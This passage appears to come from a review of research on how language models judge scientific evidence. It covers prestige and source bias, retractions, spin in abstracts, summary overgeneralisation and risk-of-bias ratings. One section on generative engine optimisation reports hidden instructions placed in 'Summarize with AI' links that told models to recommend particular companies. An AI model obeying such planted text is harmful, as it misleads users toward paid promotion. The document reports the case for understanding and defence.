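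Researchers have instead changed authors, institutions, journals and websites. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten *PNAS* papers. They replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names and an affiliation with Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they collected 402,500 responses. In every field, the model rated papers lower in quality when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

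The model also recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a paper named any author than when it was anonymous, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. An experiment on funding would therefore need a control version with an irrelevant line added, or researchers might mistake the effect of added text for the effect of the sponsor.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. The effects of gender were smaller and appeared in only some of the models. The biases became clearer when the researchers looked at the probabilities behind each score. A model may give two papers the same 6 out of 10 but give a 7 a higher probability for the one from the famous university. An audit of final scores alone can miss this bias, which may still matter for borderline papers.

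A weak reputation may affect scores more than a strong one. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8×7B and two sizes of Llama 3) score abstracts on ten criteria. They then added either a famous researcher's name or an invented CV, which was impressive or unimpressive. The unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than the impressive CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected, possibly because it contained less information about researchers and institutions.

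The way Sajeva and Merialdo selected abstracts may have exaggerated these shifts. Many abstracts already had top marks, so the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle when anything in the prompt changes. Adding an irrelevant paragraph as long as the CV would have shown how much of the shift had nothing to do with the author.

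The author's country can matter too. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes an experiment in which models judged identical texts and showed a strong bias against those attributed to a Chinese author.

### What happens when researchers change the journal or website?

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features of the text that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The study left open how models would react to the name of a source.

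Later experiments show that models react strongly to a claim's source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person or thing, each with an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. A person's academic title made only a small difference. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In a scientific literature, this would favour a sponsor that publishes one trial in several papers. Systematic reviewers guard against this by counting all reports of a trial as one study.

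The journal a paper appears in also affects whether models choose it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, pairs of papers that had the same content but were attributed to different journals or conferences. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. Their choices therefore depended on the paper's topic and not only on how famous the journal was. The models also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

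In real searches, models can choose a result from a source they prefer over one that is a better match. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. It compared results that met the same requirements and rotated their order so that each appeared in every position. Among the four most common scholarly websites, all the models favoured the same one, by 16 to 34 percentage points over an average site, and all avoided the same other one, by 5 to 26 points.

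Song and colleagues then tested pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse match came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the models chose the worse match 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. The label itself explains part of this difference, because models chose the same item more often when the researchers relabelled it with a preferred site. The requirements measure how well a paper fits a request, not how sound it is, so the experiment shows that a site's name can outweigh relevance, but not whether it can outweigh a serious flaw in a trial.

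Telling models to ignore a paper's reputation reduces its influence less than their explanations suggest. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one paper from a list, and changed the authors, journals and citation counts while keeping the titles and abstracts fixed. When told to disregard authority, the models soon stopped mentioning it, but it still affected which paper they recommended. Auditors should therefore compare a model's choices under different authors, journals and citation counts rather than rely on the reasons it gives.

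### Which reactions are justified?

A model can be right to rate a paper higher because of its authors, since their reputation can be evidence about parts of the study that a reader cannot see. Under RoB 2, for example, assessors can take into account that an experienced trials unit ran the trial. But reputation should matter less as the paper reports more, and it should not affect the rating of anything the reader can check directly. Sajeva and Merialdo's ten criteria included grammar and the accuracy of the title. Any change that an author's CV causes in those two scores is bias, because the CV has no bearing on either.

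The label must also predict reliability. The Lundh review provides evidence that company funding does. A medical journal's name is some evidence that a medical paper passed a relevant review, so part of the preference that Khan and colleagues found is reasonable. Other parts are unreasonable. For example, the models they tested often reacted differently to a news source "established in" a certain year than to one described as a certain number of years old, although both phrases give the same information.

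Models' preference for highly cited papers, described earlier, could also offset some of their distrust of company funding. In the three leading journals that Hughes and colleagues studied, companies wholly or partly funded 697 of the trials, nearly half. Those trials had a median of 285 citations, against 145 for the rest. Experiments that change one label at a time cannot show whether the preference for citations or the distrust of companies is stronger.

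Recent models can adjust how much they trust a source, at least when they know how reliable it is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models exam questions along with a source that endorsed a wrong answer. The more often the source had supposedly been right before, the more often the models followed it. Funding statements don't usually say how reliable the funder is, so a model that reads "funded by the manufacturer" has to work out what this implies for the result.

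General scepticism is a poor substitute for this judgement. In a second comparison, Shapira and colleagues had a user or a reliable source contradict the model, with the contradiction being correct half of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and the reliable source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus was much harder to mislead, but it also ignored most of the good corrections. Prompting models to resist the user also made them less willing to accept reliable sources. An instruction to distrust company trials could similarly make a model dismiss sound ones, so a test should include some sound company trials.

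Hiding all the labels would reduce prestige bias but would also remove the information a model needs to discount a study for good reason. It may be better to hide the authors, institution and journal but show the funder, conflicts of interest and registration. This would only partly work, because a model can sometimes recognize a paper without its authors' names. After Howell and colleagues removed the names, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of the ten papers, until the researchers also altered the titles and abstracts.

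### Do models follow the label or the text?

If a model recognises a trial, it might answer from memory and ignore the abstract it was given. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested this with 250 cancer trials from seven major journals. The models had to decide whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome the treatment was meant to improve. Windisch gave them the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI (the code that identifies a paper online). In two further versions, Windisch reversed the reported outcome, so that a successful trial appeared to have failed or vice versa, and scored the models against the reversed outcome.

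| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed outcome | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed outcome with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models almost always followed the text, even when it contradicted the real trial and the real DOI was attached. Given only the DOI, they could still tell positive trials from negative ones somewhat better than chance. Their accuracy, averaged equally over positive and negative trials, was 63% to 66%, against 50% for guessing. Their raw scores look unimpressive because answering "positive" every time would have been right for 58% of the trials. The models may have remembered particular trials, or inferred the journal from the DOI and guessed from its usual results. Their scores from titles are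 easier to explain, since some titles report the outcome.

This is reassuring for anyone using a model to extract results from papers, but it also means that a model will repeat a misleading outcome. Windisch asked what the abstract reported, not whether to believe it, so a model could get a perfect score while completely ignoring funding and bias.

### Do models notice retractions?

A retraction is the clearest warning in a paper's provenance, because the journal itself has withdrawn the paper. Models working from memory mostly miss retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, which gave the models the best chance of having learned about them. Journals had retracted all of the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended.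 Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models often gave incorrect explanations even for the retractions they recognised.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the full texts of papers from eight journals, they wrongly described a paper as retracted in 55 cases, about 0.1% of their usable answers. But their own appraisals could not have shown which papers deserved retraction, and would give a reader little help in finding unsound ones. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether a paper contained "clear errors" in its methods, they answered yes for most papers in every journal, and Gemma did so for at least 97%. Thelwall checked 30 papers and found only two plausible cases of such errors.

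*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes two other tests, both from 2025, of how models treat retracted papers when nobody asks about their status. In one, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned a retraction or concern. In the other, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

These results do not apply to a current chatbot that checks for retractions online. Public databases list retracted papers, so a retrieval system can look up each paper before using it, without any judgement from the model. *Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring systems on this by subtracting from one the share of supporting citations that are retracted papers used without a warning. If one of an answer's ten supporting citations were such a paper, the answer would score 0.9. Citing a retracted paper to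 explain why it was withdrawn would not lower the score.

### Companies that try to get cited

Searching the live web lets a model check for retractions, but also exposes it to pages that companies have written for it to find. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing business that helps companies appear in the answers of systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A provider writes many versions of a page to match different phrasings of a question, so that a search is likely to return one of them, and words the content so that the model will rank the client's product higher. It then posts the material on the client's website and on outside sites that these systems often cite, and keeps asking the systems questions to see what works.

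Wen and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026. Microsoft reported that some "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. In China, models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a campaign of this kind. These cases involve consumer products and do not show that drug companies or scientific publishers do the same. But a maker of sweeteners could use the same method to promote favourable studies without writing anything false.

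It is uncertain how well the method works. Of the five academic studies that Wen and colleagues compare, four used fixed collections of documents and assumed that the search would return the promotional text, and only one tested live answer engines. The companies that sell the service measure their results on live systems but publish few details.

This kind of influence is harder to discount than a sponsored trial. Journals generally ask authors to declare who funded a study, but a blog post that promotes the study may carry no such statement. One academic method improves a page's chances by adding statistics, citations and technical terms, which also make the page look more like sound evidence. Several posts promoting the same study would benefit from the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. A retrieval system could limit this by tracing each claim to the original study,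 checking who funded it, and counting all the pages that repeat the claim as one piece of evidence.

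## Does favourable wording mislead models?

A 2010 analysis found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials that failed their main comparison. Models that accept an abstract's claims without question may therefore rate many failed treatments too highly.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether favourable wording misleads 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of a cancer treatment when the trial had found no statistically significant difference on any primary outcome. For a 2014 experiment on clinicians, Boutron and colleagues had written a matched version of each abstract without this spin. They had also replaced the treatment names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers would not recognise the treatments.

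One pair of abstracts describes a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Both versions give a hazard ratio for progression of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The cancer progressed at a rate 8% lower with treatment A, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 26% lower to 14% higher. Treatment A was "as effective as" comparator B in the original abstract and "not more effective than" comparator B in the rewritten one. The original wording makes a failure to find a difference sound like proof that the treatments are equally good, although the interval does not rule out that treatment A is somewhat worse.

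### How much spin changes the ratings

Yun and colleagues asked each model the five questions that the clinicians had answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered whether the treatment would benefit patients, how rigorous and how important the study was, whether the full article was worth reading, and whether another trial would be interesting. On average, the models rated the benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Half of the 300 clinicians had read an abstract with spin and half had read one without, and those who had read spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The difference was larger for every model than for the clinicians, ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models.

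The clinicians who read abstracts with spin also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour, so some may have noticed that something was wrong.

The gap between models and clinicians may partly reflect how they use the scale. If clinicians mostly give scores between 4 and 7 while models range from 2 to 8, the same change of opinion will look larger in the models. The two versions of an abstract also differ in content. In the breast cancer pair, the rewritten version adds results on deaths and treatment failure that the original left out, so the 3.38 points combine the effects of favourable wording and missing unfavourable results. The two are equally misleading for someone who relies on the model's answer.

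### Recognising spin without allowing for it

The models could often recognise spin when asked. Yun and colleagues gave them a short definition of spin with examples and asked whether each of the 60 abstracts contained any. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. Medical training did not help, as the specialised medical models averaged 63%, about the same as general models with openly available weights (64%).

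Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the benefit 2.50 points higher when an abstract contained spin. GPT-4o Mini, which was second best at recognising spin (85%), rated it 3.57 points higher, slightly more than the average model did. Both models could recognise spin but did not discount the abstracts for it when asked about the treatment. A test that only asks models to find flaws will therefore overestimate how well they weigh evidence. A model might similarly point out, when asked, that a trial lost too many patients, but still repeat the trial's result at face value when asked about the drug.

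The test format may have widened this gap. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not work through the results before giving a rating. Newer models that reason before they answer might notice the spin without being asked, but Yun and colleagues did not test any.

The researchers tested three ways to reduce the effect. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier verdict on that question, or asked it to judge whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. The table shows how many points higher the models rated the benefit when the abstract contained spin.

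| Model | No help | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

Detecting spin and then rating the treatment worked best on average, even though the model had to judge for itself whether there was spin. It also helped models that were poor at recognising spin, which suggests that some of the improvement came from general caution. All three prompts defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts that contained it, but Yun and colleagues did not test these instructions without a label or a detection step.

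A small difference between the two versions does not prove good judgement either, since a model that rated every treatment 2 would show no difference. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected and rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for one trial, of an addition to a cervical examination, look more sensible. With no help, it gave 7 to the version with spin and 3 to the one without. When it looked for spin first, it gave 4 and 2. To check that a remedy does not simply lower every rating, researchers would need to add honest abstracts of treatments that worked and see whether models still rate those treatments highly.

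The remedies were less effective on a larger and more varied set. Yun and colleagues collected 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write versions without it. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.99 points on average. Giving the models correct labels for whether an abstract had spin reduced this to 1.05, but using their own labels left it at 2.00, no better than without labels. The models recognised spin only 60% of the time on this set, so many of their labels were wrong, and labelling an abstract with spin as free of it encourages the model to trust it. Having the models detect spin before rating the treatment still helped, though less than it had with the cancer trials.

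Spin may have had a smaller effect here because GPT-4o removed it less thoroughly than the human editors had, so the result is weak evidence that models are harder to mislead outside cancer research. It does suggest that developers who want to warn a model about spin should use a more reliable source for the warning than the model itself.

### What happens in summaries

Many people will read a model's summary of a trial rather than its rating. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarise the cancer abstracts for a ten-year-old, then had three models rate the treatments from the summaries alone. Spin in the original abstract raised the perceived benefit by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rating, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The differences were 2.50, 3.57 and 4.40 when the same models read the abstracts themselves. The summaries therefore seem to have passed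 on nearly all of the spin without adding to it, at least for these raters. No human readers rated the summaries.

For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised two versions of an abstract about a drug for childhood leukaemia, one with spin and one without. From the version with spin, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that girls did better than boys and that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". From the other, it wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

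Models can also exaggerate carefully reported findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category of people or things ("statins reduce heart attacks"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one paper concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

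Peters and Chin-Yee had language models summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion. When simply asked for a summary, DeepSeek drew a broad conclusion for 46 of the abstracts, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and Llama 3.3 70B for 89. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised these numbers to 87, 80 and 93. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one Claude model tested this way, improved, going from 31 to 24. Making the models' word choice less random worked better than asking for accuracy.

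Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising because its models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. This reading is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew a broad conclusion when summarising 40 of the 100 abstracts, twice the number of original abstracts that did so (p = 0.064).

Expert human summarisers did better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that doctors had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

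Some of the changes counted as overgeneralising are trivial, such as changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. But readers do interpret such wording differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate one-sentence research conclusions. Laypeople rated claims about whole categories as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A scientist may write "statins reduce heart attacks" as shorthand for a result in certain patients, while a model and a lay reader of its summary both treat it as a strong general claim.

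Summaries may also be too confident if the model could read only the abstract, as often happens when the full article is behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to score how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their papers. In all six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion section was the most cautious part. A model that sees only the abstract would miss this caution. The study used one model and one publisher's journals. Because the model always had the full article, the study doesn't measure how much more confident a model becomes when it has only the abstract.

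### Using the effect to find spin

If misleading conclusions can fool a model, its mistakes can be used to find them, without asking the model about spin. Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, had models judge whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, once from the abstract's conclusion alone and once from the title and full abstract. If a model judges that a trial succeeded from the conclusion alone, but that it failed from the title and full abstract, the conclusion is probably misleading.

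OpenAI's o1, the best of the three models, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97% from the full abstract. It classified ten failed trials as successful when given only the conclusion, but not when given the full abstract. In six of these, the conclusion did not mention the primary endpoint. One conclusion reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed the failed primary endpoint with successful secondary ones without indicating which was which. The other two conclusions correctly named the better treatment, but o1 did not identify it as the control.

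The method probably misses a lot of spin. The sample contained 104 failed trials, and if 60% of their abstracts contained spin, as in the 2010 analysis, the method found only eight of about 62. The trials came from leading journals, which may have less spin than average, and nobody labelled all 104 abstracts, so the share it missed is unknown. The method also cannot find spin that exaggerates the benefit of a successful treatment, because the model's verdict is "positive" either way. It may also work less well with better models, because a model that has learned to treat the omission of the primary endpoint from a conclusion as a warning sign would answer "negative" both times, leaving no discrepancy to detect.

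Windisch suggests that editors use a simpler check and ask whether a reader can clearly recognise the primary endpoint's result in the conclusion. A model could answer this question too, and it would catch the six conclusions that left the result out without raising the two false alarms.

Other spin can be detected only by comparing the outcome that researchers planned to focus on with the ones they reported. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether small open models could tell if two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Some matches take medical knowledge to recognise, such as "glycaemic control" and a blood test called HbA1c. "Pain" does not match "pain severity and knee range of motion", because it leaves out range of motion. Three models voting together classified 90% of 2,496 pairs correctly, compared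 with 79% for always answering "different". They found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the matches they reported were correct. The work dates from 2024 and 2025 and used models with at most eight billion parameters, so current models would probably do better.

### Are newer models harder to mislead?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated Yun and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. In Windisch's experiment with reversed outcomes, described earlier, the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 could nearly always tell from an abstract whether a trial had met its primary endpoint. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin almost perfectly and still rated the treatments too highly.

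In the closest test of newer models, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six gave the confident one the higher score more often than the cautious one. Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the confident version 1.3 times as often as the cautious one, GPT-5.5 2.7 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven times. At the acceptance threshold the researchers set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

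Scores changed little on average, by 0.1 points out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for Claude. These small changes affected so many of Claude's decisions because its average scores were close to the threshold. They can't be compared directly with the 3.38 points for spin, because confident phrasing throughout a paper is a milder distortion than an abstract that hides a failed result.

Most of the effect seems to come from a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "appears to", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The evidence was the same in each version, and the models had the full paper to check it against. Some penalty could still be reasonable if hedges indicate that authors doubt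 their results. But a model that behaved this way with medical trials would disadvantage authors who describe weak results honestly.

Confident wording affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than any other model, yet its scores also agreed best with those of the human reviewers, slightly better than the reviewers agreed with one another. Good agreement with experts on ordinary papers therefore does not guarantee that favourable wording will not affect a model's scores. Testing for this requires changing the wording while keeping the results the same.

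## How well do models judge the risk of bias of a single trial?

To judge a trial's risk of bias, a reader has to look past the authors' wording to how they ran the trial. Researchers test whether models can do this by giving them reports of trials that human reviewers have already rated, along with the questions from a risk-of-bias tool. The model rates each trial in every domain and overall, and the researchers count how often its ratings match the reviewers'. Most tests use either RoB 2 or the older Cochrane tool, RoB 1, in which reviewers rate a list of items as low, unclear or high risk without working through signalling questions.

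### How a high score can hide a failure

Suppose reviewers rate 80 of 100 trials as low risk and 20 as high risk. A model that rates every trial as low risk would be 80% accurate but would identify none of the high-risk trials.

Cohen's kappa reveals this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if they kept using each rating as often as they do. The reviewers say "low" 80% of the time and the model always does, so their expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.

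Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from how often the two raters use each category on average. They rate trials "low" 90% of the time on average, so with two categories the estimated chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. AC1 is then (0.8 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement.

AC1 can rank a useless model above a useful one. Suppose another model flags 20 trials as high risk, and the reviewers agree on 10 of them. It also matches the reviewers on 80 trials overall, those 10 and 70 that both rate low risk.

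| | Model that calls every trial low risk | Model that flags 20 trials, half of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed trials found | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Researchers use AC1 anyway because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers rated 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in eight domains. The reviewers gave identical ratings 81% of the time and differed on whether the risk was broadly low or high in only about 2.5% of cases. Their kappa was 0.14, while their Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for ratings that are close, was 0.96.

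The same imbalance made GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) look good. Its AC2 against the reviewers' final ratings was 0.88, which counts as "almost perfect", but its kappa was 0.20. The reviewers had settled on "low" for 924 of the 1,007 ratings, so answering "low" every time would have matched them exactly in 92% of cases. GPT-5-mini matched them exactly in 64.5%. It flagged 15 of the 25 cases that the reviewers considered probably high risk, but it also flagged more than 70 others, so only about one in six of its flags agreed with the reviewers. The researchers had even given it the passages that the reviewers used.

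For someone who plans to rely on a model, the most useful results are the share of flawed trials it finds and the share of its warnings that are correct. Many studies report these less prominently than accuracy or kappa.

### Results with RoB 1 and RoB 2

The highest scores come from an early test with a modified version of RoB 1. Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, had the autumn 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials on ten items. ChatGPT matched the consensus of three experts on 84.5% of the ratings and Claude on 89.5%. But the researchers counted only two categories, low and high, and half of the items were about who was blinded, which a reader can often look up in the paper. ChatGPT averaged 93% on the blinding items and 76% on the rest. It scored 90% on the item for "other concerns" but missed both trials in which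 the experts had a concern.

A later test with RoB 1 was less encouraging. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, took one trial from each of 75 Cochrane reviews and gave GPT-4o only the methods section. Its overall rating matched Cochrane's for 51% of the trials, and its rating for randomisation alone matched for 79%.

Agreement between models and human reviewers has usually been low with RoB 2. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2 with Cochrane's reviewers on 100 trials, and their overall ratings matched for 41%. The researchers repeated the test with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and got 45%. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude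 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. On the 20 assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, as in most reviews, it matched Cochrane 57.5% of the time.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) reported much higher agreement for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 79% in one run and 86% in another, but they tested only 29 trials and counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as the same rating. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) kept the three ratings separate. They took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses, and o3 gave the same rating as the original reviewers for 36% of them.

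*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) is the only preregistered comparison of several models using both RoB 1 and RoB 2. It tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 100 trials with each tool. Agreement was fair with RoB 1 and close to chance with RoB 2.

| Study | Model and date of test | Tool | Trials | Matching overall ratings | Kappa |
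|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, February 2024 | RoB 2 | 100 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | RoB 2 | 20 | 57.5% | – |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o, February 2025 | RoB 1 | 75 | 51% | 0.22 |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high, early 2025 | RoB 2 | 29 | 79% and 86% (two categories) | – |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | four models, spring 2025 | RoB 1 | 100 | – | 0.27 to 0.39 (single items) |
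| Nyrhi and colleagues | four models, spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 100 | – | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 50 | 36% | 0.14 |

All of these models are obsolete, so the table is not a guide to what current models can do.

The results for Gemini Flash 2.0 show the same problem as the worked example. Of the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested with RoB 2, it had the highest kappa (0.13) and AC2 (0.45), but it identified only 5% of the trials that reviewers had rated high risk. o3 identified the most high-risk trials (55%) but had the lowest kappa (0.06) and AC2 (0.17).

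In at least four of these tests, giving every trial the most common rating would have matched the reviewers more often than the model did. GPT-4o matched Cochrane's ratings on 51% of trials, while answering "high" every time would have matched them on 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reviewers on 57.5%, compared with 60% for the most common rating, and o3 matched the original reviewers on 36%, compared with 56%. On single RoB 2 domains, o3-mini-high was right about 75% of the time, while always answering "low" would have been right 79% of the time.

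The models' ratings were still more informative than giving every trial the same rating. GPT-4o rated 30 trials as high risk, and Cochrane agreed about 28 of them. But of the 24 trials GPT-4o rated as low risk, Cochrane had rated 12 as high risk, so a reader could have relied only on GPT-4o's high-risk ratings.

### From too lenient to too severe

The earlier models mostly erred by being too lenient. In the study of Claude 2, there were 18 domain ratings where Claude and the reviewers disagreed outright, one choosing "low" and the other "high", and Claude chose "low" in 16 of them. By contrast, o3 rated seven trials as high risk overall that the original reviewers had rated low, and never did the reverse. GPT-5-mini was more severe than the reviewers 33% of the time and more lenient 3% of the time.

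Rating a trial too leniently is the more dangerous error when nobody checks the ratings, because a flawed trial then enters a review as if it were sound. Rating a trial too severely mostly adds work if a person checks the warnings, but otherwise it can make good evidence look doubtful.

A severe model might still help if the trials it clears are sound, because people would then need to check only the rest. In the preregistered study, o3, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 flagged 94% to 98% of the trials about which reviewers had any concern. But only about half of the trials these models cleared had a low-risk rating from reviewers. The models flagged almost everything, so the few trials they missed made up a large part of the small group they cleared.

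### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how researchers count agreement. When Rose and colleagues merged "unclear" with "high", GPT-4o's agreement with Cochrane rose from 51% to 71%, though its answers were the same. Kappa barely changed, from 0.215 to 0.223. Merging categories could alone explain much of the gap between the 79% to 86% for o3-mini-high and the lower figures from tests with three categories.

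RoB 2 is probably harder for models than RoB 1, but the preregistered study does not show by how much. It used trials from Cochrane reviews for RoB 1 and from meta-analyses in leading medical journals for RoB 2. Its kappa for RoB 1 also covers individual items, while its kappa for RoB 2 covers only the overall rating. The worst domain usually sets that rating, so misjudging one domain can make the overall rating wrong.

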